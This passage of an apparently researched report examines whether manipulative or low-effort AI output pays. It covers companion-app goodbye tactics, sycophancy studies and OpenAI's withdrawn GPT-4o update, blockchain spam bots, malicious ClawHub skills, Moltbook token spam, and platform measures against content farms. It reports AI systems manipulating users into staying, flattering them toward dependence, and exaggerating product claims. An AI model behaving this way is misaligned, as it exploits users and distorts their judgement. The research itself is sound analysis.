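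| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer, but not because people enjoyed it. The hint of something more to say kept people there by making them curious, and some people wrote back to object because they were angry. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

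People saw every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The neediest and most forceful replies also made them more inclined to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally liable. The hint did not have these effects, but the comparison may have favoured it, because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off by itself.

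The hint made up 16% of the manipulative replies, while needy replies made up 21%, even though they held people for the least time and made many want to leave. If companies had tuned these replies for profit, the hint should be the most common tactic. Selection on revenue may have barely started to affect how apps respond to goodbyes, or the needy replies may come from something else, such as romantic fiction in the training data. Long-standing users might also find neediness more persuasive than paid strangers did.

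The time gained is also small. On Flourish, only 11.5% of conversations contained a goodbye. If the hint adds 82 seconds to each of those, it adds about nine seconds to the average conversation, or 1% of a 15-minute session. An ad-funded app that loses 10% of its users each month keeps the average user for 10 months (1 ÷ 0.10). If the monthly loss rose to 10.1%, the average stay would shorten by about 1%, cancelling the gain. The gain may be larger among heavy users, since more than half of the longest conversations contained a goodbye.

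### Flattery and the wish to return

An assistant can also bring people back by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. For general advice, these rates count only replies that took a clear position, which were a minority (885 of 3,027 for the median model).

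The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was told to either approve or disapprove of what they had done. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

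Another 1,605 people responded to written scenarios, with similar results. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not change its influence on their judgement.

The preference for flattery is less certain than it looks because the alternative was harsh. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather hear approval than that. They had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also didn't track whether participants came back.

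### How flattery can spread without anyone wanting dependence

The two versions in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment differed only in their system instructions, which an operator can change for free. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator tries two prompts, the second of which happens to be more flattering, and that 80% of subscribers renew each month with the first and 82% with the second. After a year, 6.9% of the original subscribers remain with the first prompt and 9.2% with the second. An operator who keeps the second prompt because it retains a third more subscribers has selected flattery, perhaps without reading any conversations or wanting anyone to become dependent.

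Chai tested this kind of selection on its own users and published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would keep people engaged, then used it to choose among candidate replies from another model, GPT-J. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The company did not test whether the chosen replies were more flattering or manipulative than the rejected ones.

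### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The company thinks the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

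Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response. In the first days after release, it concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

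Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is good evidence that a feedback signal can help change a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't want, though OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

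OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, so it could reverse the change for all of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

### Do these apps keep their customers?

Whether longer conversations earn more depends on how the app makes money. An ad-funded app shows more ads when users stay longer. On an app with a flat subscription, each extra message adds to the operator's computing bill and earns nothing unless it makes the user more likely to renew.

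Character.ai's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company describes "a large and engaged user base" but says it could not generate enough cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was still losing money after making its product worse. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and says the app will close if no suitable buyer appears.

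CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that some of the legal trouble came from families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app. Harm to users can therefore cost the operator money, which the last term of the profit expression accounts for. But the bankruptcy doesn't show that manipulative replies drove subscribers away, because high computing costs could also have bankrupted an app that didn't manipulate its users.

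Apple removed Talkie, which had 11 million monthly users, from its App Store in November 2026. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) attributes the removal to reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie's replies to users' goodbyes, which were among the most manipulative in the 2025 audit, do not seem to have influenced Apple's decision.

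Newer checks of companion behaviour are much smaller than that audit. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several apps whether they were human. Characters on Character.ai and Kindroid said yes, as did one of two on Nastia, while the assistant Pi said it was an AI (Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*). Some of these characters were playing human roles, and there were too few chats to show how common such answers are.

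Surveys give only a rough idea of who keeps using companion apps. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that about half of the young people in the UK who had used an AI companion were regular users, although only one in four young people trusted such companions "completely" or "quite a bit". People may therefore keep using a companion they don't much trust. The survey does not follow individual users or compare apps, so it cannot show whether manipulation helps keep people using them.

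A US inquiry could produce better data. In September 2025 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. It also demanded monthly figures on how often and how long people in each age group chat, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The companies had 45 days to answer, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the agency often takes years to publish such studies. The FTC had apparently released no findings by early December 2026. Of the companies in the 2025 audit, only Character.ai's owner received an order, so the inquiry does not cover PolyBuzz or Talkie.

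A company could not tell whether manipulation is profitable from chat time alone, even with complete figures. It would have to randomly assign new users to an ordinary or manipulative goodbye, and to a flattering or balanced prompt, then follow them for months. It would need to record cancellations, revenue and computing costs, and ask users how they were doing. Detecting a rise in monthly cancellations from 10% to 10.5% would take about 58,000 people in each group. That is far too many for most academic experiments, but two such groups would have been about 1% of Talkie's monthly users.

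## Records from open marketplaces and agent networks

Companion apps keep their sales figures private, but outsiders can study records from some open markets. The best records include failed attempts, which fraud investigations and creators' tutorials mostly leave out.

### How a bot profits from the order of trades

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, people can buy tokens from a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets the price by how much of each remains. Under a common rule, trades keep the product of the two amounts constant, ignoring the pool's fee.

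Take an invented pool with 1,000 tokens and $100,000, whose product is 100 million. A customer who pays in $10,000 raises the dollars to $110,000, so the pool keeps 909.1 tokens and hands over 90.9. But suppose a bot detects the order while it is waiting and places one trade on each side of it:

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000 | – |
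| Bot buys with $10,000 | 110,000 | 909.1 | Bot gets 90.9 tokens |
| Customer buys with $10,000 | 120,000 | 833.3 | Customer gets 75.8 tokens |
| Bot sells its 90.9 tokens | 108,197 | 924.2 | Bot gets $11,803 |

The bot makes $1,803 before fees, and the customer gets a sixth fewer tokens. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

A bot can also profit by trading only after the customer. Without the sandwich, the customer's purchase would have raised the price in this pool to $121, while the price in an identical pool elsewhere stayed at about $100. A bot that buys ten tokens in the other pool for $1,010 and sells them in this one for $1,197 makes $187. This arbitrage does the customer no direct harm.

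*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) introduced a term for the profit available from ordering transactions, now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. It described bots that watched Ethereum's public queue of waiting transactions and outbid one another in fees to get an early place. Ethereum has since moved most of this contest into auctions outside the blockchain. Only the winner's transaction normally reaches the public record, according to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf et al., 2026).

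Most of these bots are scripts, not AI agents, but they are useful evidence because the record shows what they tried, paid and gained.

### Cheap networks and speculative transactions

Base, OP Mainnet and Arbitrum are cheaper to use than Ethereum. They process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. They keep the queue of waiting transactions private, which protects customers from sandwich attacks but also hides arbitrage opportunities until it is too late to use them. Bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether an opportunity exists. Each transaction checks prices in many pools and trades only if it finds a gap.

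Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in 2025, describes a bot that made 12 cents on one trade and paid a fee of 2 cents. It sent about 350 failed transactions for every success. If that trade was typical, the bot could make money only when those failures cost less than 10 cents in total, or about 0.03 cents each.

Networks measure computing work in units called gas and charge a price per unit. Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. By this measure, spam bots used about 57% of the gas on OP Mainnet but paid about 9% of the fees. On Base they used 56% and paid 14%. Flashbots develops auctions intended to replace this kind of competition, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reports similar figures for arbitrage bots in early 2025, with 51% of gas on Base and 55%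 on OP Mainnet.

Other people bear much of the burden, because every computer that checks the network has to process the failures too. Wang and colleagues report that several data services, including Etherscan, announced they would end free access for Base because of the volume.

Two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam on Base, according to Flashbots. They kept changing the programs that sent the transactions, but the profits went to the same addresses. Counting the programs would have suggested that there were many operators. The other counts of sites, channels and accounts may mislead in the same way, because they rarely include a way to tell who collects the money.

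### What happened when fees changed

In March 2024 an Ethereum upgrade made it much cheaper for these networks to store their data. Average fees fell about tenfold, for example from $0.50 to $0.05 on OP Mainnet, according to *It's time to talk about L2 MEV*. Base also raised its capacity in stages. By June 2025 spam on Base had grown 184-fold, measured in gas, while other activity had grown 11-fold.

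Wang and colleagues explain this growth with a model in which anyone can run a bot, so bots keep entering until the average one makes nothing. Suppose a block contains opportunities worth *r* in total, each attempt costs *c*, and the network puts transactions in random order. With *S* attempts, the bots together capture a fraction *S*/(*S* + 1) of the value, because an opportunity escapes only if no attempt comes after it. Setting their revenue equal to their costs gives:

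S = r/c − 1

If the opportunities in a block are worth $1, bots make 99 attempts when each attempt costs one cent and 49 when it costs two. This calculation applies when the network has spare room, so nobody has to bid for space.

Base tested this in practice when it introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times. The prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Wang and colleagues compared equal periods before and after each step:

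| New minimum (gwei) | Date | Spam gas | Other gas | Spam's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 5 December | −40% | +9% | 26.9% to 16.8% |
| 0.0005 | 18 December | −55% | +19% | 22.5% to 9.8% |
| 0.001 | 23 January | +104% | −6% | 5.7% to 11.6% |
| 0.002 | 3 February | +48% | −6% | 9.7% to 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 20 February | −20% | −3% | 11.8% to 9.9% |

Flashbots' example bot shows why such tiny prices could matter. It used about 132 million gas for each successful trade. At an assumed $3,000 per ether, each success gained 12 cents, while the gas would have cost about 8 cents at the first minimum price and about 20 cents at the second. A bot like this could have stayed profitable at the first minimum but not the second, unless it searched more efficiently or waited for larger opportunities.

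Spam rebounded after the next two increases. Wang and colleagues suggest that prices may have been more volatile, creating more opportunities for arbitrage. From March to June 2026, spam's share of gas on Base was mostly below 10%. The comparison has no control group, but other activity grew after the two steps that cut spam most, so a general loss of interest in Base cannot explain those falls in spam.

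The effect was smaller on Arbitrum, which doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, spam fell by 23% and other activity by 16%. The formula predicts a fall of about half if nothing else changes. Three short-lived programs, two of them identical and from the same address, produced 45% of Arbitrum's spam in February. One or two operators can therefore hide the effect of a price change for weeks.

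Reducing capacity was less selective. When Base cut its capacity target by 29% in June 2025, spam fell by 34%, but other activity fell by 24%.

### Malicious and copied skills on ClawHub

AI agents have open marketplaces. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, can load "skills", which are files of written instructions, often with some code. Anyone can publish a skill on its registry, ClawHub. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings there in March and 65,175 in June.

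Estimates of the share of skills that are harmful differ more than thirtyfold. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the platform's own signals labelled over 30% of skills as suspicious or malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) scanned 66,157 skills, ran the 2,473 suspicious ones in isolation and then reviewed the evidence by hand, confirming 627 (0.95%) as malicious.

Most of the gap comes from skills labelled "suspicious". Xiong and Zhang found that one of ClawHub's three scanners, which uses a language model, had marked 22,862 skills as suspicious and only one as malicious. The three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Many useful skills also resemble harmful ones, since 58% of the skills Xiong and Zhang could read contained signs of running commands on the user's computer.

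The 0.95% figure is probably a little low, because the scanner misses some harmful skills and nobody reviewed the ones it passed. In a separate test on 234 skills, the scanner caught about 95% of the malicious ones on average.

Two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. By July, all 552 were gone from the registry, and only 23 of the 627 could still be identified there. This concentration resembles the one on Base, but it could also mean that bulk publishers are easier to catch. None of these studies reports what a malicious skill earned, so they don't show whether publishing one was profitable.

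Ordinary skills rarely leave the market, because publishers pay nothing to keep unused ones online. Of the listings that Xiong and Zhang found in June, 97.5% were still there three weeks later, although 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Downloads, stars and the number of versions did not consistently predict which listings would remain.

But copying is very common. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, a larger catalogue. They found that 66.8% had at least one near copy or adaptation, and that in 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. They estimated that the collection contained only 56,043 distinct skills.

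Some of this is legitimate reuse, such as an exact copy of a document-editing skill that Anthropic had published. But people who copy skills can also pass on faults they haven't noticed. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code patterns and traced 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern. These patterns mark code that deserves a check, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The result still shows how a trait nobody chose can spread when people copy a file for other reasons, as the model of correlated traits predicts.

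### Token promotion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and newspapers reported on its agents' debates about consciousness. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the first two months and found that 62.8% were operations involving cryptocurrency tokens rather than conversation.

Most of these posts were one short line of code that claimed a quantity of a new token. A separate service read the posts and credited the tokens to the posting account, whose operator could then move them to a blockchain wallet. Outside developers, not Moltbook, set up this system. On the busiest day, 9 February, token operations made up 356,484 of 371,221 posts, or 96%.

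Payment depended on the number of valid posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same claim posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Comments about cryptocurrency had an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for other comments. Readers' votes could make a post less visible, but they could not reduce the tokens it earned.

The boom faded within weeks. By March, agents were posting roughly as much conversation as token claims each day. Among agents that posted both and were active for at least a week, 59% moved towards conversation and 19% towards tokens. Ayan suggests that operators may have changed their agents' instructions as the tokens became less rewarding. That would be selection by adjustment, but Ayan has no data on what the tokens were worth to the operators.

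Other accounts tried to manipulate the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two apparent spam campaigns that produced 7,179 posts on 31 January, when Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Harmful posts included requests for other agents' access keys. A few days later, Moltbook added a test to verify that accounts were agents.

### Human-run and autonomous accounts

It is unclear how much of this the agents decided for themselves. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, or about 88 agents per account. A person with an agent's key could also post directly in its name.

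Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of account by their timing. OpenClaw agents normally wake at fixed intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post regularly. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours give about 1.2.

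| Ratio | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leaning autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The data include 55,932 agents, but the table covers only accounts with at least five posts. Moltbook's 44-hour outage after a security breach provided a partial check, since every operator had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were watching them closely.

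Regular timing, however, shows only that the posting was automated. The poster could be an agent choosing its own subjects, an agent following its operator's instructions, or a script repeating one line. Li's sample of 226,938 posts is also smaller than Ayan's count for 9 February alone, so it probably leaves out much of the token activity. Ayan did not try to separate human-run accounts from autonomous ones, because Moltbook does not verify who is posting.

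Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, sometimes posting within a second of one another. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. The evidence on most of the site's activity fits operators using cheap automation better than agents that found a way to make money by themselves.

### AI-made 3D models that few people buy

On Moltbook, an operator could earn tokens without pleasing anyone, whereas CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing, pays only when somebody buys. According to CGTrader's 2026 market trends report, AI-made models were one in six of the models on the site but brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue (Tangermann, 2026, *The Economy Has Spoken*).

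If both figures cover the same models and period, the average AI-made model earned about one eighteenth as much as the average other model. Part of the difference may be that newer models have had less time to sell. CGTrader can also count only the models it knows are AI-made, and sellers who expect buyers to avoid AI have a reason not to disclose its use.

In CGTrader's customer survey, 20% said they had tried AI and found it not good enough. Only 4% of people who buy models for 3D printing said that AI works well. Printing a model can make its flaws obvious, and professional buyers have to use what they buy. CGTrader presents the results as a sign that buyers distrust AI generation, but it has an interest in saying so because nearly all of its revenue comes from models not generated by AI.

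AI-made models can be profitable even when they sell poorly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hand-made model costs $200 to produce and earns $360, while an AI-made one costs $2 and earns $20. The hand-made model returns 1.8 times its cost and the AI-made one returns 10 times, so sellers would have good reason to keep uploading AI-made models that hardly anyone wants. CGTrader says that uploads of AI-made models are growing faster than purchases of them, so the average return is probably falling, but it could fall a long way before sellers stopped.

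Sales figures show that buyers in this market have largely resisted AI, though avoiding it has meant more searching. A count of listings alone would have suggested that AI was taking over the market.

### Job applications that no longer show effort

A client hiring a freelancer cannot inspect the work, because it does not exist yet. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how clients on Freelancer.com chose among applicants before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications.

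A language model scored each application from 0 to 18, mainly by how closely it addressed the particular job. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application usually scored higher, and they were also more likely to finish the job successfully. Clients therefore had good reason to prefer a tailored application, even though the text itself was worth nothing to them. Economists call this a signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 argument that an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people.

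Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores went with less time spent, and a high score no longer predicted a successful job. Clients also came to give scores less weight. Before ChatGPT, one extra point improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by about $9, but by 2024 it was worth only about $3.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
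| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications the client seriously considered, per job | About 12 | About 17 |

The 1.08-minute figure is an average for spring and summer 2024. Each application took about a quarter less time, but its chance of success fell by more than half, so applicants spent roughly 60% more time applying for each job they won. Writing faster helped an applicant only as long as the others did not do the same.

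Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and loses by simulating the earlier market without written signals. The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. More able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to cheaper rivals. Wages fell by 5%, while clients were about as well off as before because lower pay roughly offset the drop in worker quality.

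These results come from a model, and the real market has changed less. The share of jobs filled was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. The share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, though the lowest bidder also faced more competition because the number of applicants had doubled. The market has not collapsed in the way the extreme form of Akerlof's argument about hidden quality would suggest, perhaps because clients can still see ratings and past work.

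AI sellers can make a signal unreliable in the same way. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a simulated market for software tools in which agents exaggerated what their tools could do, although they had been told only to compete. When one particular model was the seller, buyers ended up choosing tools by their position in the list. In the Bidding Arena, too, agents won contracts with promises that the client could not check.

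### Inspection and the cost of a failed attempt

Buyers who can judge quality make poor work less likely to sell. But when sending an offer costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of a sale is enough to justify it, as with email spam. Buyers can therefore receive many bad offers even when they inspect work well.

| Setting | What the payer or payment system can check | Cost of a failed attempt | What happened |
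|---|---|---|---|
| Base, early 2025 | Only whether the trade is valid | A fraction of a cent | Failed trades filled about half the network |
| Moltbook tokens | Only the format of the post | One short post | Token claims made up most posts |
| CGTrader | Images and a description of the model | Generating and uploading a file | Many AI models, few sales |
| Freelancer.com | Price, ratings and the application, but not the work | About a minute | Twice as many applications, each less informative |

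On CGTrader, inspection kept most of the money away from AI-made 3D models but did not stop people from uploading them. On Base, a higher price reduced spam even though nobody judged whether a transaction was useful. Inspection mainly affects who earns money, while the cost of failure mainly affects how much people submit.

The two also affect each other, because having many offers makes inspection harder. Clients on Freelancer.com considered about 12 of 29 applications before ChatGPT and about 17 of 63 afterwards, so the share they considered fell even though the number rose.

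A fee on every attempt would affect operators very unevenly. At one cent per attempt, Flashbots' example bot would pay about $3.51 to earn 12 cents and would have to stop. Freelancers would together pay about 63 cents per advertised job, and the average winning bid was $108. But ClawHub's most prolific malicious publisher would have paid only $3.54 for 354 listings, and could easily recoup that from one stolen password. A small fee would do little to stop that kind of operator, so the registry has to find and remove the listings.

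## Platform governance: what happened when payment rules changed

Since about 2010, search engines, advertisers and banks have tried ways other than removing listings to change what operators earn, mostly against content farms and spammers run by people. Each attempt is a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare results before and after an outside event changes conditions for some operators. Few of these cases have a control group, so other causes may explain part of the effect.

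### Google demotes content farms

Demand Media mass-produced articles before AI could. Its software estimated how much ad revenue an article on a given search term would bring in over several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. More than 7,000 freelancers then produced 5,000 articles and videos a day for $10 to $20 each. The company's main site, eHow, carried several articles on the same subject, such as how to spot a fake Rolex.

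In February 2011 Google changed its search ranking to favour original work over copied or low-value pages. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reports that the change, later known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. It also reports that Panda dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people had blocked most often in Google's browser extension. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many good sites Google demoted by mistake.

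At first Panda missed eHow, which gained visibility in search while rivals such as Mahalo lost it, as Fortune's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update* (2011) reported. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to more obscure sites and began to use the data on blocked sites. This time eHow fell, though estimates of how far differ widely:

| Measure | Who measured it | Change in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
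| eHow's visibility in search results | Sistrix, a search consultancy | −66% in two months |
| Visits from search engines | Demand Media | −20% |
| eHow page views | Demand Media | −12% |
| Demand Media's visitors | comScore, an audience research firm | −25% from January to July |

Demand Media disputed the Sistrix estimate, according to Adweek's *Demand Media*. *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) reports the company's own figures. People also use the web less in summer, so part of the fall in visitors may be seasonal.

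Demand Media responded by requiring writers to know their subject, deleting thousands of redundant articles and halving its spending on cheap how-to pieces. Freelancers told Mangalindan that assignments had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500 or fewer. The company still had record revenue of $324.9 million in 2011, up 28% (*Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*, 2012), and traffic to two of its other sites doubled.

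The larger losses came later, as eHow's US visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Revenue from Demand Media's own sites was down 32% in early 2014, according to TheDomains' *Demand reports registrar revenue up 11 but eHow content continues to decline* (2014).

Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2015, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists falling ad prices and the shift to phones, where each visit earned less, as causes alongside Google's repeated changes. The company also directly cut its own revenue between 2013 and 2015 by removing a large amount of content and showing fewer ads per page, though it may have done this partly to please Google.

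Panda is still the best example of a platform making mass production less profitable without banning anyone, although it took several years and several rounds and may have hurt honest sites too. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* mentions smaller sites, some with many ads, that lost their place in the results. An AI content farm might respond differently from Demand Media, which had an expensive library and a well-known name to protect. An operator whose articles cost about two dollars each can abandon a demoted site and start another.

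### Advertisers stop buying space on MFA sites

Advertisers can cut off revenue without any action by a search engine. When ANA (2023) reported that made-for-advertising (MFA) sites took 15% of its members' spending, it urged advertisers to exclude them unless they specifically wanted them. Agencies and ad exchanges announced that they would block such sites. Within a year the average campaign ran on about 23,000 websites, down from 44,000, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA* (2024). ANA's later figures suggest a steep fall in MFA spending, followed by a small rise:

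| Period | MFA share of spending | Companies taking part | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | 21 | Open web |
| First benchmark, June 2024 | 4% | 11 | Television added |
| 2025 | 0.4% to 0.6% | 39, later 54 | Web, apps and television |
| January to March 2026 | 1.1% | 86 | Web, apps and television |

Part of the fall comes from adding television, which has few MFA sellers but receives a large share of the spending. In early 2026, internet-connected television received 47.5% of the spending that ANA tracked. If it had received the same share in the first study, and none of that money had gone to MFA, the 15% would have been 7.9%. The wider coverage could therefore account for about half of the drop.

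The companies also changed from one study to the next and, because they had volunteered, were probably more careful than most. The published figures conflict even for a single quarter. For early 2025, Digiday gives 2.3% and MediaPost's *Charting Programmatic* (2025) gives 0.4%. Digiday also reports that the median was 0.8% in the following quarter, but that some advertisers spent as much as 28.7% on MFA sites.

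Other firms saw less progress. DoubleVerify counted 19% more MFA impressions in 2023 than in 2022. In January 2024, Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* found ads on MFA sites from 16 of the 17 publicly named participants in ANA's first study. One large advertiser had spent more than $10 million on such sites, though its head of media believed its exposure was minimal. Most of Adalytics' evidence shows whether a brand's ads appeared on MFA sites, not what share of its budget went to them, so spending on these sites could still have fallen sharply.

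Some sites make themselves hard to classify by showing few ads to people who type in the address, as an inspector might, and many to visitors who arrive through a paid link. Lists of approved sites also have gaps. Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* reports that *Forbes* ran a separate section of its website where it stretched 700-word articles into 34 slides. An advertiser that approved *Forbes* would have let this section through. Five advertisers said that 10% to 28% of the impressions they had bought on the *Forbes* site since 2022 had appeared there. *Forbes* had created the section in 2017, long before the boycott.

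Private marketplaces, where a seller invites selected buyers, did not reliably keep out made-for-advertising (MFA) sites either. Communications of the ACM reported that in the spring of 2023, 106 of 136 such marketplaces with several sellers included ad space on MFA sites.

The MFA share rose to 1.1% in early 2026 as AI slop was spreading, and ANA names slop as a growing kind of MFA. But the number of companies contributing data also rose that quarter, from 35 to 66. If all of them spent equally and the original 35 stayed at 0.4%, an average share of about 1.9% among the newcomers would account for the whole increase. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which announces the next quarter's results, gives no MFA share that could settle whether slop or the change in contributors explains the rise.

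PPC Land points out that excluding made-for-advertising sites also removes most slop. The Association of National Advertisers warned in 2023 that shorter site lists should not disadvantage small or minority-owned businesses. But an advertiser that follows one auditor's advice to buy from about 1,000 sites will exclude nearly every small publisher, whatever its quality.

### Banks cut off spammers' card payments

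Email spammers could replace a blocked web address within hours, but they needed a bank to accept their customers' cards. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites to see where the money went. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software on sale.

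This concentration gave brand owners a way to cut off sellers' card payments. An investigator buys something from the site, and the card record identifies the seller's account and its bank. The investigator then complains to Visa or Mastercard, which can penalise the bank until it closes the account. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, followed sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years while brand owners and card networks used this process. Some sellers could no longer take cards and shut down, while others found new banks.

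Payment processors for illegal sellers also learned to recognise the investigators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* explains that they built filters to reject test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. These filters presumably turn away some real customers too, so the seller loses money even when the evasion succeeds.

Customers may not follow a seller to a less convenient way of paying. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. Some may have moved to a competing service, but the vDOS database cannot show this.

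An AI companion app or supplement seller depends on card payments in the same way. An ad-funded site does not charge its readers, so a complaint would have to go to the ad network that pays the operator. In either case the method works because operators find it much harder to get a new bank or ad network than a new domain name.

Payment rules can also hurt legal businesses. Banks and payment companies have frozen or closed the accounts of people who sold lawful adult material, sometimes without warning or any means of appeal. Banks have reason to be overcautious because they risk a penalty if they keep a bad customer but lose only some fees if they drop a good one.

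### A public list of authorised ad sellers

In 2017 the *Financial Times* found that fraudsters were selling other ad space on exchanges as if it were on the newspaper's website, a trade it valued at about £1 million a month. The same year IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, introduced ads.txt to stop such fraud.

A publisher places a text file on its website listing the accounts that may sell its ad space. Each line gives an exchange, an account number, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or a reseller. When an exchange offers space on that site, the buyer's software looks up the seller's account in the file and can reject the offer if the account isn't listed.

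A publisher's ads.txt file lists the companies authorised to sell its ad space, which blocks a fraudster who simply claims to represent a famous newspaper. Fraudsters adapted by selling through resellers that publishers had listed without checking. In 2020 the verification firm Integral Ad Science described one such scheme, 404bot, which invented page addresses on real publishers' sites and exploited long, neglected ads.txt files. The firm estimated that 404bot had cost advertisers at least $15 million.

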